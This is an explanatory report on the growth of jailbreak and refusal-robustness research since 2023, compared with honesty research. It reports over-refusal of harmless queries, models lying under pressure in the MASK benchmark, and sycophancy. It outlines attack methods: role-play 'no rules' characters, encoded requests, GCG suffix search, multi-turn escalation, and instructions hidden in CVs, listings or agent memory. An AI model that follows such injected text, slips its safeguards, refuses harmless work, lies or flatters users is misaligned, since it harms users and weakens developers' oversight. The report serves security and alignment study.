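# The growth of research on jailbreaks and refusal robustness since 2023, and what it says about the neglect of honesty research

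## What is jailbreak and refusal research, and why set honesty research beside it?

Large language models are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to hold a conversation. Developers also train them to decline some requests, such as requests for help with building weapons. Researchers call this *refusal*. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Research on jailbreaks and refusal includes both finding such inputs and building models and filters that resist them.

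Honesty researchers study a different failing in the same chatbots. They ask whether a model's statements match its beliefs, so far as a model can have beliefs, and how an outsider could detect a mismatch. After ChatGPT appeared, jailbreak research grew from a handful of papers to hundreds a year, which raises the question of whether honesty research has been neglected in the meantime.

### One forbidden request

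In a January 2026 post about its defences, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the Chemical Weapons Convention category that includes nerve agents. A user might ask for a nerve agent in plain words.

The first obstacle is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests. In one common form, people mark the more harmful of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well with the second model. A chatbot trained this way will normally refuse the plain request. But the training produces a tendency to refuse, not a fixed rule that checks each request against a list of banned topics, so a request in an unusual form may fall outside what the training covered.

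The second obstacle is a misuse classifier, a separate model that screens the chatbot's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. In the system Anthropic described, a low-compute detector checks every exchange using the chatbot's activations, the numbers its network computes while it processes text. The detector passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, which examines the question and answer together because an answer can look harmless without the question. Developers now routinely stack defences like this, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, an article on the International AI Safety Report.

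A jailbreak has to get past all of it. Most jailbreaks work on only some requests. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single methods that work across many different forbidden requests, because someone trying to make a weapon needs answers to a long series of questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper behind Anthropic's post, therefore counted a jailbreak as universal only if it drew out highly detailed answers to every one of a set of target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

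Developers look for these holes by red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. When a program or another model does the searching instead of people, the red-teaming is automated. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted forbidden requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. A chatbot that refuses everything would bring that rate to zero, so researchers also watch for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers caused about one extra refusal for every 260 harmless queries, which amounts to many refusals on a popular chatbot.

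### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A user who jailbreaks a chatbot is the attacker, but in a prompt injection the user is usually the victim. According to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), the attack comes from a third party who hides instructions in material that the model will read for the user. For example, someone asks an AI to compare apartments, and one listing contains text telling the AI to recommend it whatever the user wants. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application. Language models are vulnerable because they process instructions and data as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between the two, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fix this completely.

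A prompt injection can produce acceptable output, such as an apartment recommendation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection attacks, therefore defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by its mechanism, which is overriding an application's or a user's instructions. An attack with no such instructions to override is not an injection, however it is worded. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) separates the two by the attacker's objective, and adds that the attacker in a jailbreak is typically the user.

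In practice, people confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing "prompt injection" where the writer meant jailbreaking, and some studies of jailbreaks list prompt injection as a jailbreaking technique. This makes papers on either topic harder to count, since a search for one term also returns work on the other.

### From stop signs to chatbots

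Attacks on trained models through their inputs are older than chatbots. In the 2010s researchers found that small, deliberate changes to a picture could make an image-recognition system misread it, and they called these altered inputs adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe well-known cases in which stop signs were misread as speed-limit signs and altered images caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes. The field borrowed from computer security the practice of specifying what an attacker knows and can do. It also gave *robustness* its present sense, the ability of a system to withstand such attacks.

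Researchers had tried the same thing on text, but the inputs they found were often gibberish, or ordinary sentences with a seemingly random character changed. These showed that a model could fail, but little about how it would fail in use. In February 2022, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, instead used one language model to write questions in normal English, a chatbot to answer them, and a classifier to flag the offensive answers. They described the method in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Half a million questions, written without any examples to imitate, produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. When the team rewarded the question-writing model for provoking offensive replies, the rate passed 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. Automated attackers still face this tradeoff between succeeding often and finding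 different weaknesses.

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to try to make an AI assistant behave badly in conversation. They collected 38,961 attacks, about 80% of them from some 50 workers. The assistant ran on models of three sizes, prepared in four ways. Models trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other kinds showed no such trend. The hardest to attack at any size was a system that generated sixteen answers and kept the least harmful, though it tended to achieve this by being evasive. Ganguli and colleagues recognized that a model can be harmless simply by refusing to help.

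Both papers dealt largely with harmful things the chatbot itself might say, such as insults, slurs or somebody's telephone number. The testers were researchers and paid workers, and the systems were prototypes. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, anyone could test a chatbot. People began trading jailbreak prompts on Reddit and Discord almost at once, and one Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking gained 12,800 members in six months.

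The fullest record of that first year is *Do Anything Now*, by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023). They gathered 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord servers and prompt-sharing websites. Users had marked 1,405 of these prompts as jailbreaks. The study is often cited for its 131 jailbreak "communities", which are families of similarly worded prompts sorted by a program, not groups of people. Most of the families are tiny, and only 11 have nine or more prompts. In the oldest and most widespread of these 11, users ask the chatbot to play a character to whom the rules supposedly do not apply.

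Of the 803 user accounts that had shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining and reposting their prompts for more than 100 days, and the most active produced 36 prompts in about eight months. From September 2023, sharing moved to websites that collect prompts, which supplied over three quarters of new jailbreaks in the following months.

Shen and colleagues also tested how well the prompts worked by combining five from each of the 11 larger families with 390 questions in 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. A response counted as a success for the attacker only if it answered the question, so an explanation of what a botnet is, with no steps for building one, counted as a failure. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its release, answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, 69% on average with one, and nearly all with the most effective one.

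The prohibited categories included political lobbying and legal opinions, on which models gave way most easily, so a high average success rate does not mean that the models were giving weapons instructions at that rate. The figures also went out of date quickly. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, 39 of the 55 prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time, although rewording a tenth of the most effective prompts restored much of their effectiveness. One published attack can lead to two more findings, a patch and a modified attack, and each new model gives researchers another target.

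### Honest but wrong, right but dishonest

Whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests is a separate question from whether it tells the truth. A jailbroken model that gives a correct recipe for a nerve agent has failed badly at refusal but has said nothing false. A model can also refuse the same request by lying that it doesn't know any chemistry.

Honesty differs from truthfulness. In a 2021 call for research proposals, Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, defined a truthful system as one that avoids saying false things and an honest system as one that asserts only what it believes. A model that believes the Earth is flat is being honest if it says so, even though the statement is false. If it instead says the Earth is round because that answer scores better on science quizzes, it is being dishonest, even though the statement is true.

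The distinction matters in practice because most tests compare a model's answers with the facts and so reward knowledge. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy and honesty separately. A model is accurate when its belief matches the truth. It lies when it says something that differs from its belief and intends the listener to accept it. To estimate the belief, the test asks the same question several times in neutral terms and checks that the answers agree. It then places the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some purpose, such as writing a press statement for a client with something to hide, and compares what the model says with that belief. An evasive reply does not count as a lie. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60).

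Comparing a model's answers with and without pressure is a simple form of lie detection, which means judging from a model's words or internal activity whether it is saying something it believes is false. The comparison treats the unpressured answer as the model's belief, so a model that told the same lie every time would seem honest but misinformed. To detect that lie, researchers would have to uncover the model's latent knowledge, meaning what it represents internally but does not report.

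It is unclear what would count as finding out what a model knows. Evans gave the example of a language model that can predict that a scientist would answer "yes" to some question and a layperson "no", which leaves open whether the model itself knows that the answer is yes. One approach is to use a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, to look for patterns that track truth and falsehood. The low-compute detector in Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks is also a probe, but it looks for signs of a harmful exchange rather than a falsehood.

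### A yardstick for effort

A neglected problem receives little effort, so one more unit of effort may achieve a lot, because returns diminish as a field grows. Suppose that each doubling of the number of researchers on a problem produces the same amount of progress. Then one more researcher adds about ten times as much in a field of 30 as in a field of 300, provided the two problems are equally important and tractable. That is a strong assumption, since a field may be small because nobody can see how to make progress in it.

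Judging whether a field is neglected also requires a comparison class, meaning another body of work to measure it against, because nobody can tell from the number alone whether 50 papers a year is a little or a lot. The choice of comparison class can settle the answer in advance. Every safety topic looks neglected compared with all of machine learning, while honesty research might look well studied compared with some narrow specialty.

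Jailbreak research was an available middle choice for comparison with honesty research. Both fields study the same models. People attack the chatbots that Ren and colleagues tested for lying, and one of the four kinds of system that Ganguli and colleagues attacked in 2022 was instructed to be "helpful, honest, and harmless." Both fields also cover the same years. Evans described safety-motivated research on truthful models as a new area in 2021, and the paper by Perez and colleagues followed in February 2022, so neither field had a long head start.

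Some people have also done both kinds of research. Ethan Perez led the DeepMind study and was an author of both Anthropic's red-teaming paper and *Constitutional Classifiers++*. He also led a 2022 study that tested for sycophancy, the tendency of models to shift their answers to please the user. Ren and colleagues cite that study among the evidence on dishonesty. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the DeepMind study, had earlier helped devise a training game in which AI systems debate each other before a judge, and Evans listed that game among the promising ways to make models truthful. These two careers show that a person equipped for one kind of work could take up the other, though they are little evidence about the field as a whole.

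## How fast has the literature grown since 2023?

Nobody keeps a complete list of papers on jailbreaks and refusal, but several groups have counted parts of the literature. The two counts with comparable yearly figures both grew about eightfold from 2023 to 2025. Researchers at a cybersecurity company found 45 papers describing attacks on language models in 2023 and 365 in 2025. At ten AI conferences, papers on AI safety rose from 160 to 1,282 over the same period. The match is partly a coincidence, because the first count covers preprints about attacks, while the second covers peer-reviewed papers on every kind of AI safety, most of which are not about jailbreaks.

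### Attack papers in a company's database

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, set out to catalogue attacks and produced a growth curve along the way. They work at the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks. They started from 932 papers on arXiv, the site where AI researchers post papers before peer review or without it. All 932 came from a public database of language-model vulnerabilities that Promptfoo, a company selling software for testing AI applications, maintains. A language model read each paper and listed the attacks that someone could carry out on a model in use, as opposed to attacks that tamper with its training. It found none in 69 of the papers. The other 863 break down like this:

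| Year | January–June | July–December | Total | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 42 | 45 | |
| 2024 | 74 | 120 | 194 | ×4.3 |
| 2025 | 183 | 182 | 365 | ×1.9 |
| 2026 | 259 (to 10 April) | | | |

An expert who checked 13 papers by hand found that the model had missed 9 of 85 attacks and invented none. Such errors hardly affect the number of papers, because a paper is counted if the model finds at least one attack in it. This rule also makes the count broad, since it includes a paper on a new defence if the paper describes the known attacks used to test it. Most of the attacks in these papers are not new.

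A bigger worry is that Promptfoo does not publish its rules for including papers, so a change in how thoroughly its staff collect them would look like a change in the field. Three papers is very few for the first half of 2023, when people were already sharing jailbreak prompts online, and Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that their collection leans towards recent work. If Promptfoo began collecting papers thoroughly only later, the table overstates the growth from 2023 to 2024.

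The database's coverage also looks incomplete. Iyer and colleagues looked up the papers cited in an independent survey of attacks on AI agents, and the database contained 8 of the 26 that were within its scope. If coverage were that low throughout, the true total would be about 2,800 rather than 863, but one survey on one topic is weak evidence for that. Missing papers would distort the growth rate only if the share missed changed over time.

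The 2026 figure covers only about 100 days, because Iyer and colleagues stopped collecting on 10 April, although they label it as the first half of the year. That is 2.6 papers a day, compared with one a day in 2025. Some of the increase may be due to Promptfoo becoming less selective about what it adds to the database. Of the 305 papers from 2026 that Iyer and colleagues began with, 46 (15%) contained no attack of the relevant kind, compared with under 4% of all earlier papers. The 2026 intake therefore seems to include more papers at the edge of the subject, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase is due to this.

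### Safety papers at ten conferences

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) counted safety papers to argue that the field overlooks harm to Black communities, but the growth figures do not depend on that argument. They collected the papers that ten conferences accepted for their main programmes from 2020 to 2025, which gave them 69,290 papers with usable abstracts. Four of the conferences were in machine learning, three in natural language processing and three in AI ethics.

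Silva and Oduro used language models to sort the papers by title and abstract. They preferred this to a keyword search because words such as "alignment" can refer to lining up images as well as to the behaviour of AI systems. In the first stage, a cheap model put each paper into one of four classes: safety; ethics; reliability and explanation of narrower systems; or general machine learning. They told it to keep doubtful cases, and it kept 3,172 safety papers. In the second stage, another version of the model reassessed those papers using much longer instructions. It scored how central safety was to each paper, discarded those in which safety was only a minor point, and assigned each of the remaining 2,182 to one of 19 main topics.

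Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control. They classified research on attacks against language models as safety, but put attacks on image-recognition systems, such as the altered stop signs of the 2010s, under reliability.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
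| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–22 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers rose eightfold between 2023 and 2025. The conferences grew by a factor of 1.9 over that period, and safety's share of the programme grew by a factor of 4.3. For comparison, AI ethics papers from the same conferences, sorted the same way, rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025. That was only somewhat faster than the conferences grew, and safety overtook AI ethics in 2025.

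The reliability of these numbers depends on the second stage of sorting. To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had a model from a different company repeat both stages on samples of the papers. In the first stage, the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper 98% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the second stage, they agreed on whether safety was central enough to keep a paper 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer dominates, and 77% of papers passed this stage. A statistic less affected by this imbalance was 0.79. One of the study's authors also judged the 34 sampled papers on which the models disagreed at this stage and agreed with the main model on 29. For the first stage, the same author disagreed with the main model on 18 of 30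 such papers, each time because it had kept a paper it should have dropped.

Silva and Oduro note that the share of papers passing the first stage is about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the final share in every year, and conclude that the trend is real. It is, but the growth multiple depends on how strictly one defines a safety paper. Adding 1.5 points to the 2020 and 2025 shares changes them from 0.5% and 6.4% to about 2% and 8%. By this broader count, safety's share of the conferences grew fourfold from 2020 to 2025 instead of thirteenfold, and the number of safety papers grew about fivefold from 2023 to 2025 instead of eightfold.

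### How much of it is about jailbreaks?

Silva and Oduro's breakdown by topic covers all six years together:

| Main topic | What it covers | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | how models work inside | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | attacking models to find weaknesses | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | training models to behave as intended | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | resisting hostile inputs | 127 | 5.8% |
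| Safeguards | protections around a model | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | supervising work that people cannot easily check | 113 | 5.2% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | testing for harmful or unreliable output | 91 | 4.2% |
| Agent foundations | theory of how agents reason and decide | 37 | 1.7% |
| Scheming and deception | models that mislead their developers or users | 14 | 0.6% |
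| Ten other topics | | 95 | 4.4% |

Counting only red-teaming papers underestimates the amount of jailbreak and refusal research. Adding adversarial robustness and safeguards brings the total to 673 papers, or 31% of the safety literature at these conferences. Some alignment training research also belongs in the count because it covers refusal training, but much of it concerns other behaviour. Silva and Oduro also recorded methods separately from topics, and 21.4% of the safety papers involved designing an attack.

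Silva and Oduro give no yearly figures for red-teaming. If it made up the same share of papers in 2025 as over the whole period, the ten conferences accepted about 250 red-teaming papers that year. The true number is probably higher, because the mix of topics shifted towards attack and defence. In 2020, 56% of safety papers were about understanding models, mainly through interpretability. By 2025 that share had fallen to 33%, while the share about attacking, defending, constraining or testing models had risen from 18% to 60%. This last category includes all alignment training, so it is too broad to measure jailbreak research.

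Some areas published more papers even as their share of safety research fell. There were only 34 safety papers in 2020, so each one made up about 3% of the total. Interpretability and related work grew from about 19 papers to more than 400 while its share shrank. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because other areas grew many times over while its own output stayed roughly level, at about 6 papers in 2020 and 8 in 2025.

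Silva and Oduro's count also leaves out much jailbreak research. It excludes workshops, journals, preprints and conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. JailbreakBench and AgentDojo, two widely used tests of attacks on models, appeared in such a track. None of the ten conferences it covers specializes in computer security, although security conferences also publish jailbreak papers.

### Why the totals differ

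Other researchers have arrived at totals between 116 and 14,648, mostly because they were counting different things.

Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the largest number in *LLLMs*, which aimed to cover all research on the limitations of large language models, from weak reasoning to social bias. They gathered nearly 250,000 papers from arXiv and leading conferences, dated January 2022 to March 2025, and used a keyword search to narrow them to 64,110. A language model then rated from 0 to 5 how much each abstract discussed limitations. Its ratings matched those of human readers about as well as the readers matched one another. The team kept the 14,648 papers that scored 3 or more and used a program to group them by topic.

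Kostikova and colleagues grouped 12,261 arXiv papers on the limitations of language models by topic. One method put 15.9% of them, or about 1,950 papers, under security, which covers jailbreaks, other hostile prompts and backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training). A second method, which allowed a paper several topics and separated privacy from security, gave a share closer to a tenth. The survey therefore found between one and two thousand security papers. Iyer and colleagues cite it as evidence that the number of papers on language-model security has reached five digits, but only the survey's total for limitations of every kind is that large.

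Singh and Gupta (2026), in *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, found only 410 papers for nearly the same period. They searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed publications, so they missed papers that appeared only on arXiv. A paper also had to mention language models, a type of attack such as jailbreaking or prompt injection, and the word "security" or "vulnerability", which excluded papers that discussed jailbreaks purely in terms of safety or alignment. But the search terms also covered attacks that extract a model's training data, which is a different subject, and nobody screened the results by hand.

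Singh and Gupta report average growth of 114% a year, slightly more than a doubling. This average depends entirely on the first and last years of the series. The first year had very few papers, and the data include a few early-access papers dated 2026, so the exact figure means little. The papers' average age is more informative. It was about four months, so most of this peer-reviewed literature was less than a year old.

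The smallest counts come from reviewers who read the papers and removed duplicates. In *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched six databases and the major conferences for work from 2022 to August 2026, then followed citations in both directions. They found 271 candidate attacks and 88 candidate defences, and narrowed these by hand to 116 and 63. These are counts of distinct methods rather than papers, so a method reused in fifty later papers counts once. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to working systems built on language models, has a final list of 198 references that propose attacks, defences or both, and sets aside another 81 that survey or analyse the subject.

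Definitions of safety vary just as much. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found 2,874 papers purely on safety at twelve conferences. That is more than Silva and Oduro's total, even though the data lacked the 2025 editions of two of the largest conferences. Roytburg and Miller included workshops and most research on robustness and explanation. When Silva and Oduro compared the two sets of labels, only 27% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety were also labeled safety in *Whose Safety?*. Most of the rest were labeled reliability or general machine learning.

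A broad definition of the field makes the literature appear to grow more slowly, because most of the growth happened in a small part of the field. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, papers on responsible AI at leading conferences rose from 992 in 2023 to 1,278 in 2024, an increase of 29%. Over the same year, the number of safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count rose by more than 260%.

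### Attacks and defences

Mia and colleagues began with three candidate attacks for every defence and ended with fewer than two. They kept 72% of the defences but only 43% of the attacks, because many of the candidate attacks were duplicates or off topic. A raw count of attack papers therefore exaggerates the imbalance between attacks and defences.

The ratio of attack papers to defence papers also varies widely between surveys of the literature. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) tallies the attack and defence papers that earlier surveys cited. For language models, a 2024 survey cited 53 attack papers and 30 defence papers, and a 2025 survey cited 37 and 17. Of two surveys from 2026, one cited 25 attack papers and 31 defence papers, and the other cited 41 and 8. Changes in the field can hardly explain such a large difference within one year, so the two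 surveys' authors must have been looking for different things. Attack papers also outnumbered defence papers outside research on chatbots, with 56 to 31 in a 2026 survey of adversarial examples, the older line of work on altered inputs.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar machines that AI models control, lists 58 attacks and 61 defences, so the two are nearly equal in this area. Across all the counts, attack papers on language models probably outnumber defence papers by roughly two to one, though the ratio varies widely by topic and by who is counting.

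### Is growth slowing?

Growth has slowed in percentage terms. Iyer and colleagues' count of papers in the attack database more than quadrupled in 2024 and nearly doubled in 2025, while Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers grew 3.6-fold and then 2.2-fold. But the number of papers added each year kept rising, from 149 to 171 in the database and from 420 to 702 at the conferences. Growth rates nearly always fall as a field gets bigger, since going from 45 papers to 194 takes far fewer new researchers than growing at the same rate from 365 to 1,570.

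Part of the early growth in Promptfoo's database may also be an artefact of it holding too few papers from 2023. On arXiv, papers matching Kostikova and colleagues' language-model keywords doubled between 2023 and 2024. Limitations became a more common subject within that research, and security's share of the work on limitations rose rapidly until the middle of 2023, then levelled off at around a tenth. These trends imply that security papers somewhat more than doubled in 2024, well short of the fourfold rise in Promptfoo's database. They also suggest that researchers were turning to security from other subjects in early 2023, and that security research has since grown mainly because research on language models and their limitations has grown.

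That is still very fast by the standards of science. Contaldi (2026) found in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* that submissions to arXiv have grown by about 9% a year for three decades, doubling every eight years. Even the slowest yearly increase in Iyer and colleagues' data is ten times that rate.

The most recent evidence is the hardest to interpret. Iyer and colleagues found 183 papers in the first half of 2025, 182 in the second half, and 259 in the first 100 days of 2026. AI tools that write papers could explain the jump. Contaldi found that submissions to arXiv as a whole accelerated between December 2025 and February 2026, just after the release of models that can work on their own for long periods. But the acceleration was greatest in mathematics and did not appear in the AI categories, which is evidence against this explanation for jailbreak papers. It is not decisive, because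 some researchers post jailbreak papers under computer security instead.

It is too early to tell from conference figures whether the apparent plateau is real. Silva and Oduro left out 2026 because several conferences had not published their papers, and the 2025 programmes consist largely of work finished before the plateau would have begun. Research on newer targets, at least, is still growing quickly. The survey of robots and similar machines lists 5 attacks from 2024, 21 from 2025 and 30 from the first seven and a half months of 2026.

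## What have attack papers studied, and how much of it was new?

Attack research began with prompts that people wrote by hand and has since spread to automated search, models used to attack other models, long conversations, images and sound, and AI agents. Researchers still work on all of these. When papers on the subject mention an attack, they present it as their own invention a little less than one time in five. That figure is easy to misread, and it doesn't settle a complaint from inside the field that most new jailbreak papers are no longer worth writing.

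### From handwritten prompts to agents

Researchers first studied how ordinary users talk a chatbot out of refusing. They collected the prompts that people traded online after ChatGPT's release and sorted them by strategy, such as deceiving the model or claiming special privileges. The jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues gathered were on average 50% longer than ordinary shared prompts, and they often combined several strategies. Five of them succeeded 95% of the time against both GPT-3.5 and its successor GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

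Writing jailbreak prompts by hand took a lot of effort, and developers could often patch them easily. In July 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that a program could find jailbreaks instead. Their method, GCG, searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a forbidden request. The search needs access to a model's internals, but the strings it found also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard, whose internals the team could not see.

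Automated search for attacks is harder with text than with images. A program attacking an image-recognition system can change every pixel slightly and calculate which changes bring the system closer to a mistake. A program attacking a language model has to change whole words or fragments of words, so it can't make the same gradual adjustments. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, point out that programs found the strongest attacks on image-recognition systems, while the best attacks on language models often came from human experts.

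From October 2023 researchers also used language models as the attackers. Perez and colleagues had done this in 2022 to provoke offensive replies. The new question was whether a model could, like human jailbreakers, write a request in ordinary language, read the refusal and try again. Later attackers also learned from experience. The one in *JailbreakSkill* (2026) adds to and reuses a library of attack skills. Methods that use a language model as the attacker are now the most varied family of methods for generating attacks. Iyer and colleagues, whose database of attack papers supplied one of the growth curves above, list 36 types, compared with 26 types of GCG-style search.

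By 2024 researchers were also asking whether a model that refuses a single message would keep refusing over a long exchange. In *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2026), a review of 272 studies, Hong, Wu and colleagues distinguish attacks that spread a harmful aim over several harmless-looking messages from attacks that escalate gradually. A filter tuned to catch a single openly harmful message can miss both kinds.

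Some papers test whether safety training carries over from text to images and sound. This work partly returns to the altered pictures of the 2010s, but the attacker now wants a harmful answer rather than a wrong label. Iyer and colleagues list 48 types of jailbreak that use images, sound or video. The security company Gray Swan confirmed 14,448 jailbreaks from 41,233 submissions in a public contest against models that read images.

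Agents plan, use tools and keep a memory, so an attacker may be able to make them do harmful things as well as say them. Mia and colleagues sort attacks on agents by whether they target the conversation with the user, the agent's planning, its tools, its memory or its messages to other agents. An attack on the memory can take effect in a later conversation, after the attacker has left. In tests on two small models, they found that a defence could block the harmful final answer while the agent's plan, memory or use of tools remained unsafe. Researchers who checked only the final answer, as most did with chatbots, would have counted the defence as a success.

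Research on agents has changed which kinds of attacks the field studies. Iyer and colleagues merged 6,366 mentions of attacks into 2,521 distinct attacks and sorted them by what the attacker wanted. In the second half of 2023, 92% of the distinct attacks aimed to get harmful output past a model's safety training. By early 2026 that share had fallen to 74%, while the share that aimed to make a system take unauthorized actions had risen from 5% to 16%. Attacks that steal information or disrupt a service made up the rest. Attacks on safety training still grew in number, but more slowly than other attacks. When a second model re-sorted 200 of the attacks, its label for the attacker's aim matched the original 94.5% of the time, so sorting errors are unlikely to explain the change in shares.

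### What the novelty rate measures

Iyer and colleagues counted an attack as novel when the paper mentioning it presented it as its own. By that definition, 1,173 of the 6,366 mentions (18.4%) were novel.

The novelty rate is a share of attack mentions, not of papers, so it can be low even if every paper contains something new. If every paper introduced one new attack and compared it with five old ones, the rate would be only 17%. The real figures are similar. The average paper in the database mentions 7.4 attacks and presents 1.4 of them as its own, though some papers present several and others none.

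| Period | Attacks mentioned per paper | Presented as the paper's own, per paper | Novelty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 6.0 | 1.6 | 26.9% |
| January–June 2024 | 7.1 | 1.4 | 19.1% |
| July–December 2024 | 8.1 | 1.2 | 14.7% |
| January–June 2025 | 7.6 | 1.3 | 16.8% |
| July–December 2025 | 7.9 | 1.4 | 17.9% |
| January–10 April 2026 | 6.8 | 1.4 | 20.4% |

The novelty rate fell until late 2024, partly because authors had more old attacks to discuss. The number of new attacks per paper also fell, but it has since recovered about half of the loss. The language model used to read the papers tended to miss lesser-known attacks, which may have lowered the measured rate, but Iyer and colleagues note that this would not explain the rise since 2024. So there is no sign that researchers are running out of attacks they present as new.

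The novelty of those attacks is harder to establish. Iyer and colleagues looked for conflicting or suspicious novelty claims, reviewed 76 by hand and rejected 33. Most of the rejected claims were generic labels or duplicates from the same paper, and only five were rediscoveries that failed to credit the original. That left 1,133 of the 2,521 distinct attacks with a claim to novelty. Iyer and colleagues call this an upper bound because they could not detect a false claim unless another paper in the database contradicted it.

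A new attack also need not be a new type of attack. The 2,521 attacks fall into 401 types, about six per type. Iyer and colleagues count an attack as novel even if it belongs to a type that already contains dozens of others. One type, for example, includes 126 ways of altering an image, 40 of them novel. Their novelty rate therefore does not show that roughly a fifth of newly reported attacks "genuinely extend the taxonomy", as they write. The number of types is also rough, since Iyer and colleagues recommend splitting the largest ones, and two experts who sorted the same sample of attacks chose the same type only 70% of the time.

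The novelty rate was 22% for jailbreaks, 31% for prompt injection and 40% for attacks that extract private information, but only 11% for methods of generating attacks. Iyer and colleagues take the last figure as a sign that work on such methods has moved from discovery to refinement. It could also be low because researchers keep returning to the same few methods. GCG appears in 376 papers, 44% of those with any relevant attack, and AutoDAN appears in 259. On Gray Swan's website, Zou and colleagues say that their 2023 paper, which introduced GCG, set off a "gold rush" of research on jailbreaking and defence. They have an interest in saying so, but the number of papers that mention GCG makes the claim believable.

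GCG also appears under 29 different names. Iyer and colleagues counted every variant of the wording as a separate name, so the figure does not mean that 29 teams passed the technique off as their own. But the inconsistency makes it hard to tell from their titles whether two papers study the same technique, and a reader who counted names would greatly overestimate the number of attacks.

### "Do not write that jailbreak paper"

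In April 2025 Javier Rando, a researcher in machine-learning security, argued in the blog post *Do not write that jailbreak paper* that jailbreaks were becoming "a new ImageNet competition". ImageNet is a collection of labelled pictures on which research teams competed for years to classify images more accurately. In his view, academics were now competing in the same way for slightly higher attack success rates, and learning little about why models were vulnerable.

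Rando objected only to the attack papers that came after the early work. The first jailbreak papers showed that users could get past refusals by changing the form of a request, and GCG and the use of models as attackers were fundamentally new approaches. A typical later paper, as Rando described it, takes models already known to be vulnerable to some method and shows that a variant works 5% more often. Rando noted that researchers testing a model's robustness still used the original GCG rather than its slightly improved successors.

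For comparison, Rando pointed to the buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an attacker write data past the end of the memory set aside for it. After a famous article explained how to exploit the flaw, the contributions that mattered were fundamentally new ways to exploit it and defences against it. Security researchers did not write hundreds of papers on further examples.

The version of the post on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a leading machine-learning conference, sets out what a jailbreak paper at a major conference should do:

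- It should reveal a vulnerability in a model or defence that its makers claim is robust, using requests that the model's own policy forbids.
- It should not repeat a known weakness. Another fictional scenario or another encoding adds little, and neither does a small change that gets an old attack past a patch.
- It should explore new threats as models change, such as those that come with images or with agents.

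*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how new recent attacks are. It used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks and classified each by how it packages the harmful request. Eleven wrap the request in a story or role, and another eleven disguise it and have the model reconstruct it. These are close to the role-playing and encoding attacks that Rando considered exhausted. Fifteen of the attacks date from June 2025 or later, after Rando's post, and ten of those still use one of the two approaches.

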